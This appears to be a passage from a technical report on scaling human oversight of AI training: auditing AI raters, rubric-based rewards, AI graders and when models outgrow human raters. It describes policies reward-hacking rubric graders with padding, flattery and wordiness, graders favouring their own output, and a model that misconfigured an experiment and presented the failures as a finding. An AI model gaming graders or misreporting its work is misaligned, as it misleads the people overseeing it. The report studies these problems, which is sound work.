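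Such mistakes can damage training more than one would expect from their number, because an AI rater that confidently approves one kind of wrong answer repeats the mistake whenever it labels an answer of that kind.

The remedy is to have specialists check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out how to do this. The developer sorts the verdicts into bands by confidence, picks items at random within each band, and weights each band's result by its size:

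overall accuracy = sum over bands of (share of all items in the band × accuracy found in the band).

Suppose an AI rater has labelled 10,000 items, 8,000 of them confidently. Specialists check 160 of the confident labels and find 8 wrong (5%), then check 40 of the doubtful ones and find 16 wrong (40%). The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%, which is about 1,200 wrong labels. A developer who checked only the doubtful labels would miss the 400 or so errors among the confident ones.

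The estimate is sound even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores are used only to sort the items into bands. It is more precise when each band gets checks in proportion to its size. In a test with 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points with proportional numbers and 4.6 when every band got the same number, because that put too many checks in tiny bands.

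Findings from an AI rater's low-confidence labels may not apply to its confident ones. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people audited an AI model's labels on 293 randomly chosen records and on all 35 records with low-confidence labels. In the random sample they mostly added labels that the model had missed (136 added, 30 removed), but in the low-confidence records they mostly removed labels. A developer who had looked only at the low-confidence records would have made the model apply fewer labels, when it usually applied too few already.

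The sample also has to be large enough. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) reports a check of 49 randomly chosen records that two automatic graders had both accepted. All 49 were correct, but at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, which would cost about $5,400 at $18 each or $60,000 at $200 each.

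Another AI rater can't do this job alone. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found six factual errors in 60 items of medical training data, and two AI judges each found only three of the six. An AI rater can still reduce the number of human checks when the developer uses those checks to measure and correct for its error rates, but only if the rater separates right answers from wrong ones well. Choi and colleagues tried this method on 56 pairings of an answering model and a judging model, and it needed fewer human labels than a direct audit in only six. Several of the judges accepted too many wrong answers.

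Random selection protects the result even when the AI raters are poor. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI labels with random human checks so that the developer can look at the running result and stop at any point. The method's error guarantee held when the researchers gave all the AI judges the same bias and when they made the judges' errors strongly correlated.

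Auditors should judge each item before they see the AI rater's verdict, which may sway them as it swayed DeepMind's raters. As with other gold labels, a second specialist should settle any disagreement. If the confirmed errors cluster in one kind of question, such as drug interactions, the developer can send all such questions to specialists, however confident the AI rater is.

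## Extending specialist judgement with rubrics, reference answers and AI graders

A specialist's label covers one answer, but if the specialist writes down what a good answer must contain, an AI grader can use those notes to grade every answer a model gives to that question.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 medical questions and sampled 16 answers to each, so one training pass through the questions takes about 320,000 scores. If specialists spent ten minutes on each score at $110 an hour, one pass would cost nearly $6 million. They could instead spend an hour per question writing notes that an AI grader can reuse on every pass, but that would still cost $2.2 million. Gunjal and colleagues avoided that expense by having AI models write the grading criteria from existing reference answers.

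### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, each with a weight. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and

score = weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria.

The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of the number from a reward model trained on preference labels.

One rubric from the medical collection covers a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but he should get only about 150 mEq at first because correcting too fast can cause harm.

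Suppose a model gives two answers. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains why the first correction should be partial. The long one goes through the patient's test results, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
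| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says the test results show severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | No | First half only |
| Avoids recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk | 1 | Yes | No |

The short answer gives the formula's result without showing the working, so it meets the first criterion and scores 15 out of 23, or 65%. The long answer scores 8 (35%) if the grader requires both halves of a criterion, and 13 (57%) if one half is enough. If the short answer had left out the formula, it would have scored 43%, and a lenient grader would have ranked the long, unsafe answer above it.

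The weights are part of the problem, because an answer loses only one point for recommending the full dose without a warning. A physician checking this rubric might give any such answer zero.

### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 others. The grader gave an overall mark from 1 to 10 in every run, but its guidance differed between runs.

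| What the grader had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The AI-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as the physicians' own. A specialist may therefore need to supply only a good answer, which a model can turn into criteria. AI-written rubrics produced without the reference answer were hardly better than grading directly against a reference. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

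These scores may overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main HealthBench tests, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well on both. Gunjal and colleagues also found a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, where the answers are multiple-choice and scores depend much less on the grader's judgement.

Developers have since used rubrics with much larger models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Mehta and colleagues, who trained models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on criteria written by experts. The models also improved on tests of AI agents that were not used in training. The survey also cites Chen and colleagues, who used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. This combination worked better than either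 method alone.

### Grading against a reference answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reference answer helps a grader. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, which took about an hour each to write, clean and verify. The same professionals then judged six models' answers, with three of them marking each answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test and left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

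The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers agreed with the human ones, using Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so values are easier to compare within a row than between rows. GPT-4o was a poor grader on questions it couldn't answer unless it had a correct answer to compare with. This is a serious problem in the intermediate range, because a grader that resembles the policy will tend to be least reliable on the questions the policy gets wrong, where correction matters most in training.

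A good reference answer can matter more than a more capable grader. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them.

A model can also write the reference answer. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own answers worked nearly as well as human-written references once people had confirmed them. The average kappa across the graders was 0.61, against 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no reference. Subtly wrong references lowered the average to 0.21. GPT-4 often made such errors when writing references for the existing test, where 15 of its 40 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

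Confirming an answer should be quicker than writing one, but Recchia and colleagues found that reading an answer first can make a person too confident in it. This is less of a risk for a specialist who works out at least the main result before reading the answer.

A trusted reference can also let people without specialist training grade answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers and the relevant documents. With those materials, the task needed no special legal expertise, and the two agreed at a kappa of 0.88. An AI grader matched the human verdicts 88.3% of the time. It approved only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they weren't specific enough. For training, rejecting right answers is probably better than approving wrong ones, though a policy might learn to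 pad its answers with detail.

### AI graders in specialist fields

A grader without a reference answer has to rely on its own expertise. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of AI answers to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

| Field | Specialists with one another | GPT-4 with specialists | GPT-4 told to act as a specialist |
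|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

The four-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist is weak evidence that the instruction helps, because with 25 requests per field it amounts to one request.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer about diabetes because it didn't stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists worried about overwhelming a client.

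In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models newer than GPT-4 on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. The models had the same written guidelines as the experts. Four models without extended reasoning averaged 64% to 69% accuracy. Asking them to reason step by step usually made them slightly less accurate, and two reasoning models did significantly better in only a few comparisons. Letting three models discuss their labels helped, but one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its labels even when the others were right.

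Accuracy varied more within a field than between fields. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47.0% on another. Law is therefore too broad a category for deciding whether to trust a grader.

Two other legal studies had conflicting results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI grading of answers to a Polish qualifying exam for public-procurement adjudicators differed substantially from the examining committee's marks. But in *BriefMe* (2025), reviewers rated an AI grader's scores for legal arguments above those of human assessors, at 4.6 against 2.4 to 4.2 on one task and 4.9 against 3.1 to 4.3 on another. The *BriefMe* tasks were summarising and completing arguments from legal briefs, which may depend less on reaching the right legal conclusion than the exam does.

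Tools can make up for some of what a grader doesn't know. Web search can show whether a cited case exists, and running a program can show whether it crashes. Jain and colleagues' AI rater searched the web before each verdict. In *DUET* (2026), the grader examines the spreadsheet a model has produced, along with screenshots of it, instead of relying on the model's description. After each round, an AI model reads the grader's reports alongside the files and rewrites the grader's instructions to fix any general weakness.

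A grader that opens the file can catch an empty column or a total that doesn't add up, but it may still miss a depreciation method that doesn't suit the company. Running code can miss errors too, since the misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment often passed every test the raters wrote.

The safest course is to test each grader on the task it will grade. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used 100 expert-labelled examples for this, chosen to include both good and bad outputs. If a grader matched 85 of the 100 labels, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad grader but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

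### Graders that favour their own style

AI graders also tend to overrate their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that models approved wrong answers more often when they had written them. The difference was largest when the grader had no reference or used its own answer as one, and human references reduced it. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that newer models still have the problem.

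Feedback training makes this worse than it would be in a one-off test. If the grader and the policy come from the same family, the policy starts out with habits the grader rewards, and training strengthens them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the typical ways policies get undeserved marks from rubric graders. Its testbed lets researchers plant a chosen bias in the grader and see when the policy begins to exploit it.

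### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

A policy can earn a high rubric score without giving a better answer, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It can exploit a grader that misapplies the rubric or satisfy a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the grading but took no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

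| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training run graded by GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training score kept rising. In the run with the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end.

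Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, the answer was on topic but did not make the required point.

A specialist can make the first mistake less likely by splitting compound criteria. "Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose" could become two items, each with part of the original weight.

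Even with a better grader, training improved the model's results on the rubrics but made its answers worse overall, as judged by a panel of three models. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

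This probably happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that it was true or avoided something undesirable. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A specialist can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than they can list all the ways it might mislead.

AI models had generated these rubrics, but physicians' rubrics also mostly reward including something. In HealthBench, such criteria carry 76% of the weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses one such criterion, that the answer should tell the user to consult a healthcare provider. The dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study also liked this advice. But once it earns points, a model can add it to every answer, whether or not the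 user needs a doctor.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not show that the rubrics' emphasis caused the decline, and they ran each set-up only once. Their panel consists of AI models too, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. AI judges often favour long answers, so the panel's preference for the untrained model's shorter answers is more convincing.

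### Repairing a rubric before and during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The grader applies the same reduced list to all the answers to a question, but the list changes from step to step, so the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies a few familiar criteria. This may reduce gaming of the listed criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

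One remedy is to add criteria for common faults, but these have to target the faults the model actually makes. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without the pitfall criteria that an AI model had written. They suspect that writing useful ones takes someone who can anticipate how the model will go wrong. A specialist could read a sample of high-scoring answers, find what is wrong with them and write criteria for those faults.

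The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers look for such gaps before training. They have AI attackers probe each task, some seeing only what the model being trained would see, and they also do trial training runs. They remove tasks with credible shortcuts and return them only after repairing and rechecking them.

Developers also need to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a second grader. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With the weak grader, the training score did not indicate this peak. The signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric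 itself, because it compares the policy with its own attempt to satisfy that rubric.

### Updating the grader with fresh feedback

Even a good grader becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy's answers become less like those the grader was prepared for. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to keep correcting the grader with limited expert feedback. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment.

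The expert was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the research plans. It wrote a detailed critique of an output and gave a score out of 100. A *proxy grader*, based on the same model as the policy, supplied the much larger number of scores needed for training. The basic procedure was a loop:

1. Train the policy on the proxy grader's scores.
2. Check a small sample of new outputs with the expert, and stop when the expert's scores fall.
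3. Collect the expert's written feedback on fresh outputs.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy grader, then resume training.

Ye and Benton, like Burns and colleagues before them, measured success as the share of a performance gap recovered. The gap ran from the untrained policy to a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 scores. Direct training raised the scores the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

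| Proxy grader | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions updated with a rubric | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, smaller budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

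The rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where the grader did at least as well with its original instructions. In both settings, almost all the benefit came from the first rubric rather than later revisions. Writing a rubric took only ten graded examples. The story experiment used roughly 3,000 expert samples, mostly to choose between rubrics and to check whether quality had begun to fall.

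Fine-tuning changed the proxy grader itself by training it to reproduce the expert's assessments. These graders were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for quality to drop. The graders still needed fresh feedback, though. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the beginning, a grader trained only on the untrained policy's work did not recover the full gap, but graders from the second and third rounds did.

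The expert's written comments mattered even more. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with the same amount of data as the larger story budget, failed within 200 training steps after every update. In a smaller experiment, a grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. A developer paying a specialist to read an answer should therefore ask for reasons as well as a score.

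Carefully choosing which outputs to send for feedback did not improve the rubric and example-based graders. Ye and Benton tried outputs that the proxy scored inconsistently and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert, and neither beat a random selection. Careful selection did help the methods in which people label suspicious preference pairs, but those methods could learn from thousands of labels, while the graders could take in only five or ten examples at a time.

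Fine-tuning with "ten times fewer" assessments still requires thousands of them. The smallest budget started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. Fine-tuning the story grader on too few examples made it agree less with the expert. If a human specialist took half an hour to write each critique, the first 3,000 would take 1,500 hours and cost $165,000 at $110 an hour. Each update would add $82,500.

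No human specialist took part in the grading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works with one. Opus's scores for the same story varied by four or five points, but it could write thousands of long critiques without getting tired or bored. Several specialists would also disagree with one another, and a grader trained on all their comments might learn an inconsistent standard. Opus's judgement may have been unusually easy for Haiku to imitate because both are Claude models.

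Recovering 100% of the gap also means only that Opus scored the trained model's work as highly as that of a model trained entirely on Opus's own scores. If Opus scored clichés highly or missed flaws in experiments, a perfect proxy grader would do the same. Ye and Benton tested two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and neither task had an answer key that could expose such mistakes. A test with human specialists could start with a field such as tax or drug dosing, where other specialists can check the trained model's answers against known facts.

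## Detecting when models pass each group of raters and changing the pipeline

A developer can switch to specialists too late, after ordinary raters have spent months rewarding wrong answers, or too early, while an ordinary rater's 80-cent label is still as good as a specialist's $200 one. The raters can't give much warning, because people who miss a mistake don't know they missed it, so the developer has to measure the raters and the model on the same task and repeat the measurement as the model changes.

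### Signs that a model has passed ordinary raters

The most direct test uses questions with two candidate answers. An ordinary rater and the model each choose one, and when their choices differ, specialists decide between them. If the specialists side with the model in more than half of these cases, the model has passed the raters on that kind of question.

A growing gap between ordinary raters' labels and specialists' labels is easier to observe, but it can have more than one cause. The two groups may see the same facts but want different things, as the crowd workers and specialists may have in the empathy study. The developer should therefore compare their labels on correctness alone before comparing their overall preferences.

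Approval can also rise between training rounds even if the model hasn't improved. In this invented example, ordinary raters approve every correct answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss.

| Training round | Ordinary raters approve | Specialists find correct | Planted errors that raters catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55% | 80% |
| 2 | 73% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 64% | 41% |

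Approval rises in the second round because the model gives more right answers. After that, it rises only because raters approve more wrong answers. These false approvals grow from 9% to 21% of all answers. Wen and colleagues found much the same pattern with real raters.

The last column of the table comes from *planted errors*, which are mistakes that specialists insert into correct outputs. The developer mixes these altered outputs into the raters' normal work and can easily check whether a rater caught each mistake, because its location is known. The mix should also include unaltered correct outputs, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every planted error. None of the altered outputs should enter the training data as good examples.

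Planted errors can give false reassurance if they are easier to find than the model's own, as they were for the flaw detector in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It is safer to use recent mistakes that the model made and specialists caught. The developer should replace them after each round, because raters may miss the model's newer mistakes even if they still catch the older ones.

### How large a check set must be

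Suppose specialists have set gold labels for a *check set* of 400 two-answer questions. Ordinary raters choose correctly on 280 of them (70%) and the model on 300 (75%). They disagree on 100 questions, of which the model gets 60 right and the raters 40. The model's lead is five percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(60 + 40 − 20²/400) / 400 ≈ 4.9 points.

The true lead could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, barely enough to conclude that the model is ahead. With 100 questions and the same percentages, the interval would be about −5 to +15 points, so the raters might still be better.

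If the model and the raters disagree on a quarter of the questions, an observed lead of ten points needs about 90 questions to stand out from chance, a lead of five points about 380, and a lead of two points about 2,400. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real lead needs roughly twice as many questions. The verdicts should also come from many raters, because 400 verdicts from five people mostly reflect those five people rather than the whole group.

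These numbers apply to each kind of task separately. A set of 400 gold labels costs $16,800 for short chemistry answers, at $42 per reviewed label, and $183,200 for long professional tasks, at $458 per label. A developer may therefore have to settle for detecting only large differences on the long tasks.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but it can become inaccurate when the model changes. The *Remote Labor Index* measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that its researchers tuned to match human verdicts on four older models. On two newer models, the judge estimated success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human evaluators found rates of 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly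 the right order. A developer can use such a judge to help choose between two versions of a model, but it would indicate far too early that the model had caught up with professionals.

How often to repeat the check depends on how fast models are improving. Models stayed in the intermediate range on GPQA's hardest questions for between 18 months and a little over two years, so a yearly check could have missed much of that period. Repeating the check after each major training round seems sensible, though this schedule is untested.

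### Signs that a model has passed specialists

It is harder to tell when a model passes specialists than when it passes ordinary raters, because specialists usually decide who is right. One test is a blind comparison, in which specialists judge the model's work against their colleagues' without knowing which is which. If they choose the model's work about half the time or more, specialists no longer have an advantage in producing it. A tie should count as half a win. A model that wins 30% of comparisons and ties 40% also loses 30%, so it is only level with the specialists even though it "wins or ties" 70% of the time.

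A second test measures whether specialists can still improve the model's work. One group of specialists corrects a sample of outputs, and another compares the corrected versions with the originals. If the second group prefers the corrected version only half the time, the corrections add nothing that other specialists can see. Some of the correctors should work out their own answer before they read the model's, to guard against relying on it too much.

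Neither test shows that specialists have become useless as judges. A physician may write a worse answer than the model and still notice a wrong dose in the model's answer. Specialists stop being reliable judges when most of the faults they report turn out not to be real. Checking this requires independent evidence, such as a laboratory result, a program or a full derivation.

A model may therefore surpass specialists at writing answers and at judging them at different times, possibly years apart. Once it writes better answers than specialists do, a developer has less reason to pay them to write example answers. Their criticism stays valuable until the model also judges answers better than they do.

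### Medicine

Medical chat seems to lie between those two edges. HealthBench Professional tests replies to clinicians about consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. Replies written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

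The same model scored 48.1 outside that version, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, almost exactly the physicians' score. A developer checking whether a model has passed physicians must therefore specify its tools and instructions as well as its name.

OpenAI built the test, and some features of it may favour AI models. OpenAI later ran the test on Anthropic's models using what it calls the intended procedure, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. If GPT-5.4 also graded the original results, it was grading its own answers. Rubrics also tend to favour fuller answers, which would lower the score of a doctor who writes a good but brief one. Other features made the test harder for the models. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the test included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as it otherwise would have.

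Direct judgements by physicians gave a similar result. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' on every quality it judged, including accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed less often than the physicians did.

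The panel could still find faults in the model's replies, and even GPT-6 Astra falls well short of full marks on HealthBench Professional when graded on physicians' criteria. OpenAI has kept paying physicians for this kind of criticism. They have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies, and their comments become rubrics. The physicians in the comparison worked without AI, so it didn't test whether a physician working with the model would have done better than either alone.

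Finding faults in everyday cases is becoming expensive. The Decoder reports that before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their normal work and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate. At that rate, a doctor would read about 250 replies to find a bad one. If each reply took ten minutes to review at $110 an hour, each fault would cost about $4,600 to find. Doctors' time is probably better spent mostly on hard or dangerous cases, with a small random sample of everyday ones to catch unexpected problems.

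### Professional work

Results for office and freelance work vary much more. In the 2026 GDPval poster, the best models won or tied about 74% of comparisons with experienced professionals. This suggests that professionals no longer have a general advantage on these tasks, though the size of any lead the models have depends on how many comparisons were ties.

Newer GDPval scores mostly compare models with one another. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a score of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. A relative score like this can keep rising without showing whether professionals can still improve the models' work.

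On the Remote Labor Index, models remain behind professionals on most projects but are gaining quickly. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some of the improvement probably comes from a better setup for the agents. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, the newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that sent poor work back.

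Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the criteria met. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability.

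It took training to spot the mistakes. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who had run such experiments would have checked the settings, but an ordinary reader would have had little reason to doubt the conclusion.

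The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. GDPval compares two pieces of work to find which is better, while Epoch's test measures whether a manager would accept the work. A model's work can often be better than a professional's and still need correcting. In Artificial Analysis' (2026) AA-Briefcase test, where models sort through thousands of messy files, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

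Tidy test tasks can also make a model look closer to professionals than it would be at work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the tasks in these benchmarks as well defined and fairly self-contained. A specialist who knows the client may find faults in the model's work that nobody could see from the written brief alone.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has moved furthest from human judging because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A model can therefore earn a reward for a correct proof even if no person could have found it or has time to read it.

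In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Checking a proof of that length by hand could have taken specialists months or years.

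Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but physicists still have to check that those definitions describe the physical theory. Lean will also accept a proof of a subtly weaker statement than the intended one, so specialists have to check the statement too. They can check a short statement much faster than a long argument, so a few of them can supervise far more work.

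The need to translate ordinary proofs into formal language used to limit machine checking. Anthropic reported in November that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, so developers can probably now use machine checking for much more of mathematics. People still have to judge whether an explanation is clear or a result is interesting.

### Why one field can lie on both sides of an edge

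A model's accuracy depends on what a particular task requires, so it can vary within a field and even between tasks that arguably belong to the same job. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. When they asked the same model for a more ambitious graphic in the house style, it produced a cluttered one.

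How long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether models can do it well. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they struggled to transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Overall rankings hide similar differences. In a July 2026 test of office software, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first of 28 models at customer service and twentieth on tasks in the Teams category. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model has a record score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2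 Astra, first across 11 fields such as law, finance and chip design, but calls it bad at software engineering.

Ordinary raters may be able to judge one part of a piece of work but not another. For one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. An ordinary rater could fairly say that the picture looked good, but only someone who opened the 3D file and knew what it should contain would notice that the picture wasn't made from the 3D model.

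A developer should group tasks by what it takes to check them, such as looking up a fact, running a program, opening a specialised file or knowing a client's circumstances.

### Who should label what at each stage

The check set results for each group of tasks determine who labels that group. The last column shows whether researchers have tested the advice or whether it only follows from other findings.

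| Work | Before the range | Inside the range | Above the range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions of fact | Ordinary raters | AI rater where it is confident, people where it is doubtful | Programs and experiments, or AI raters where neither exists | Tested inside the range on one fact-checking task; otherwise inference |
| Technical or dangerous items | Ordinary raters, with specialists checking a sample | Specialists, with a second one for disagreements with the model | Specialists, who must support each fault they report | Inference from accuracy and cost |
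| Rubrics and reference answers | Seldom worth the cost | Specialists write or confirm them | Specialists add criteria for new faults | Training on rubrics tested; adding criteria for new faults is inference |
| Random audits of confident AI verdicts | Not needed while people label everything | Specialists | Specialists using tests or derivations | Sampling method tested; benefit to the trained model is inference |
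| Old labels | Keep | Recheck factual labels by subject, then relabel or retire | Also retire specialist labels that a reliable test contradicts | Relabelling suspicious pairs tested against crowd labels; retiring groups is inference |
| Intent, clarity and taste | Users and ordinary raters | Users and ordinary raters | Users and ordinary raters | Mostly argument from principle |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence on one model as it improved from the level of ordinary raters to that of specialists. The DeepMind routing study, for example, measured the accuracy of labels at a single point and did not train a model on them.

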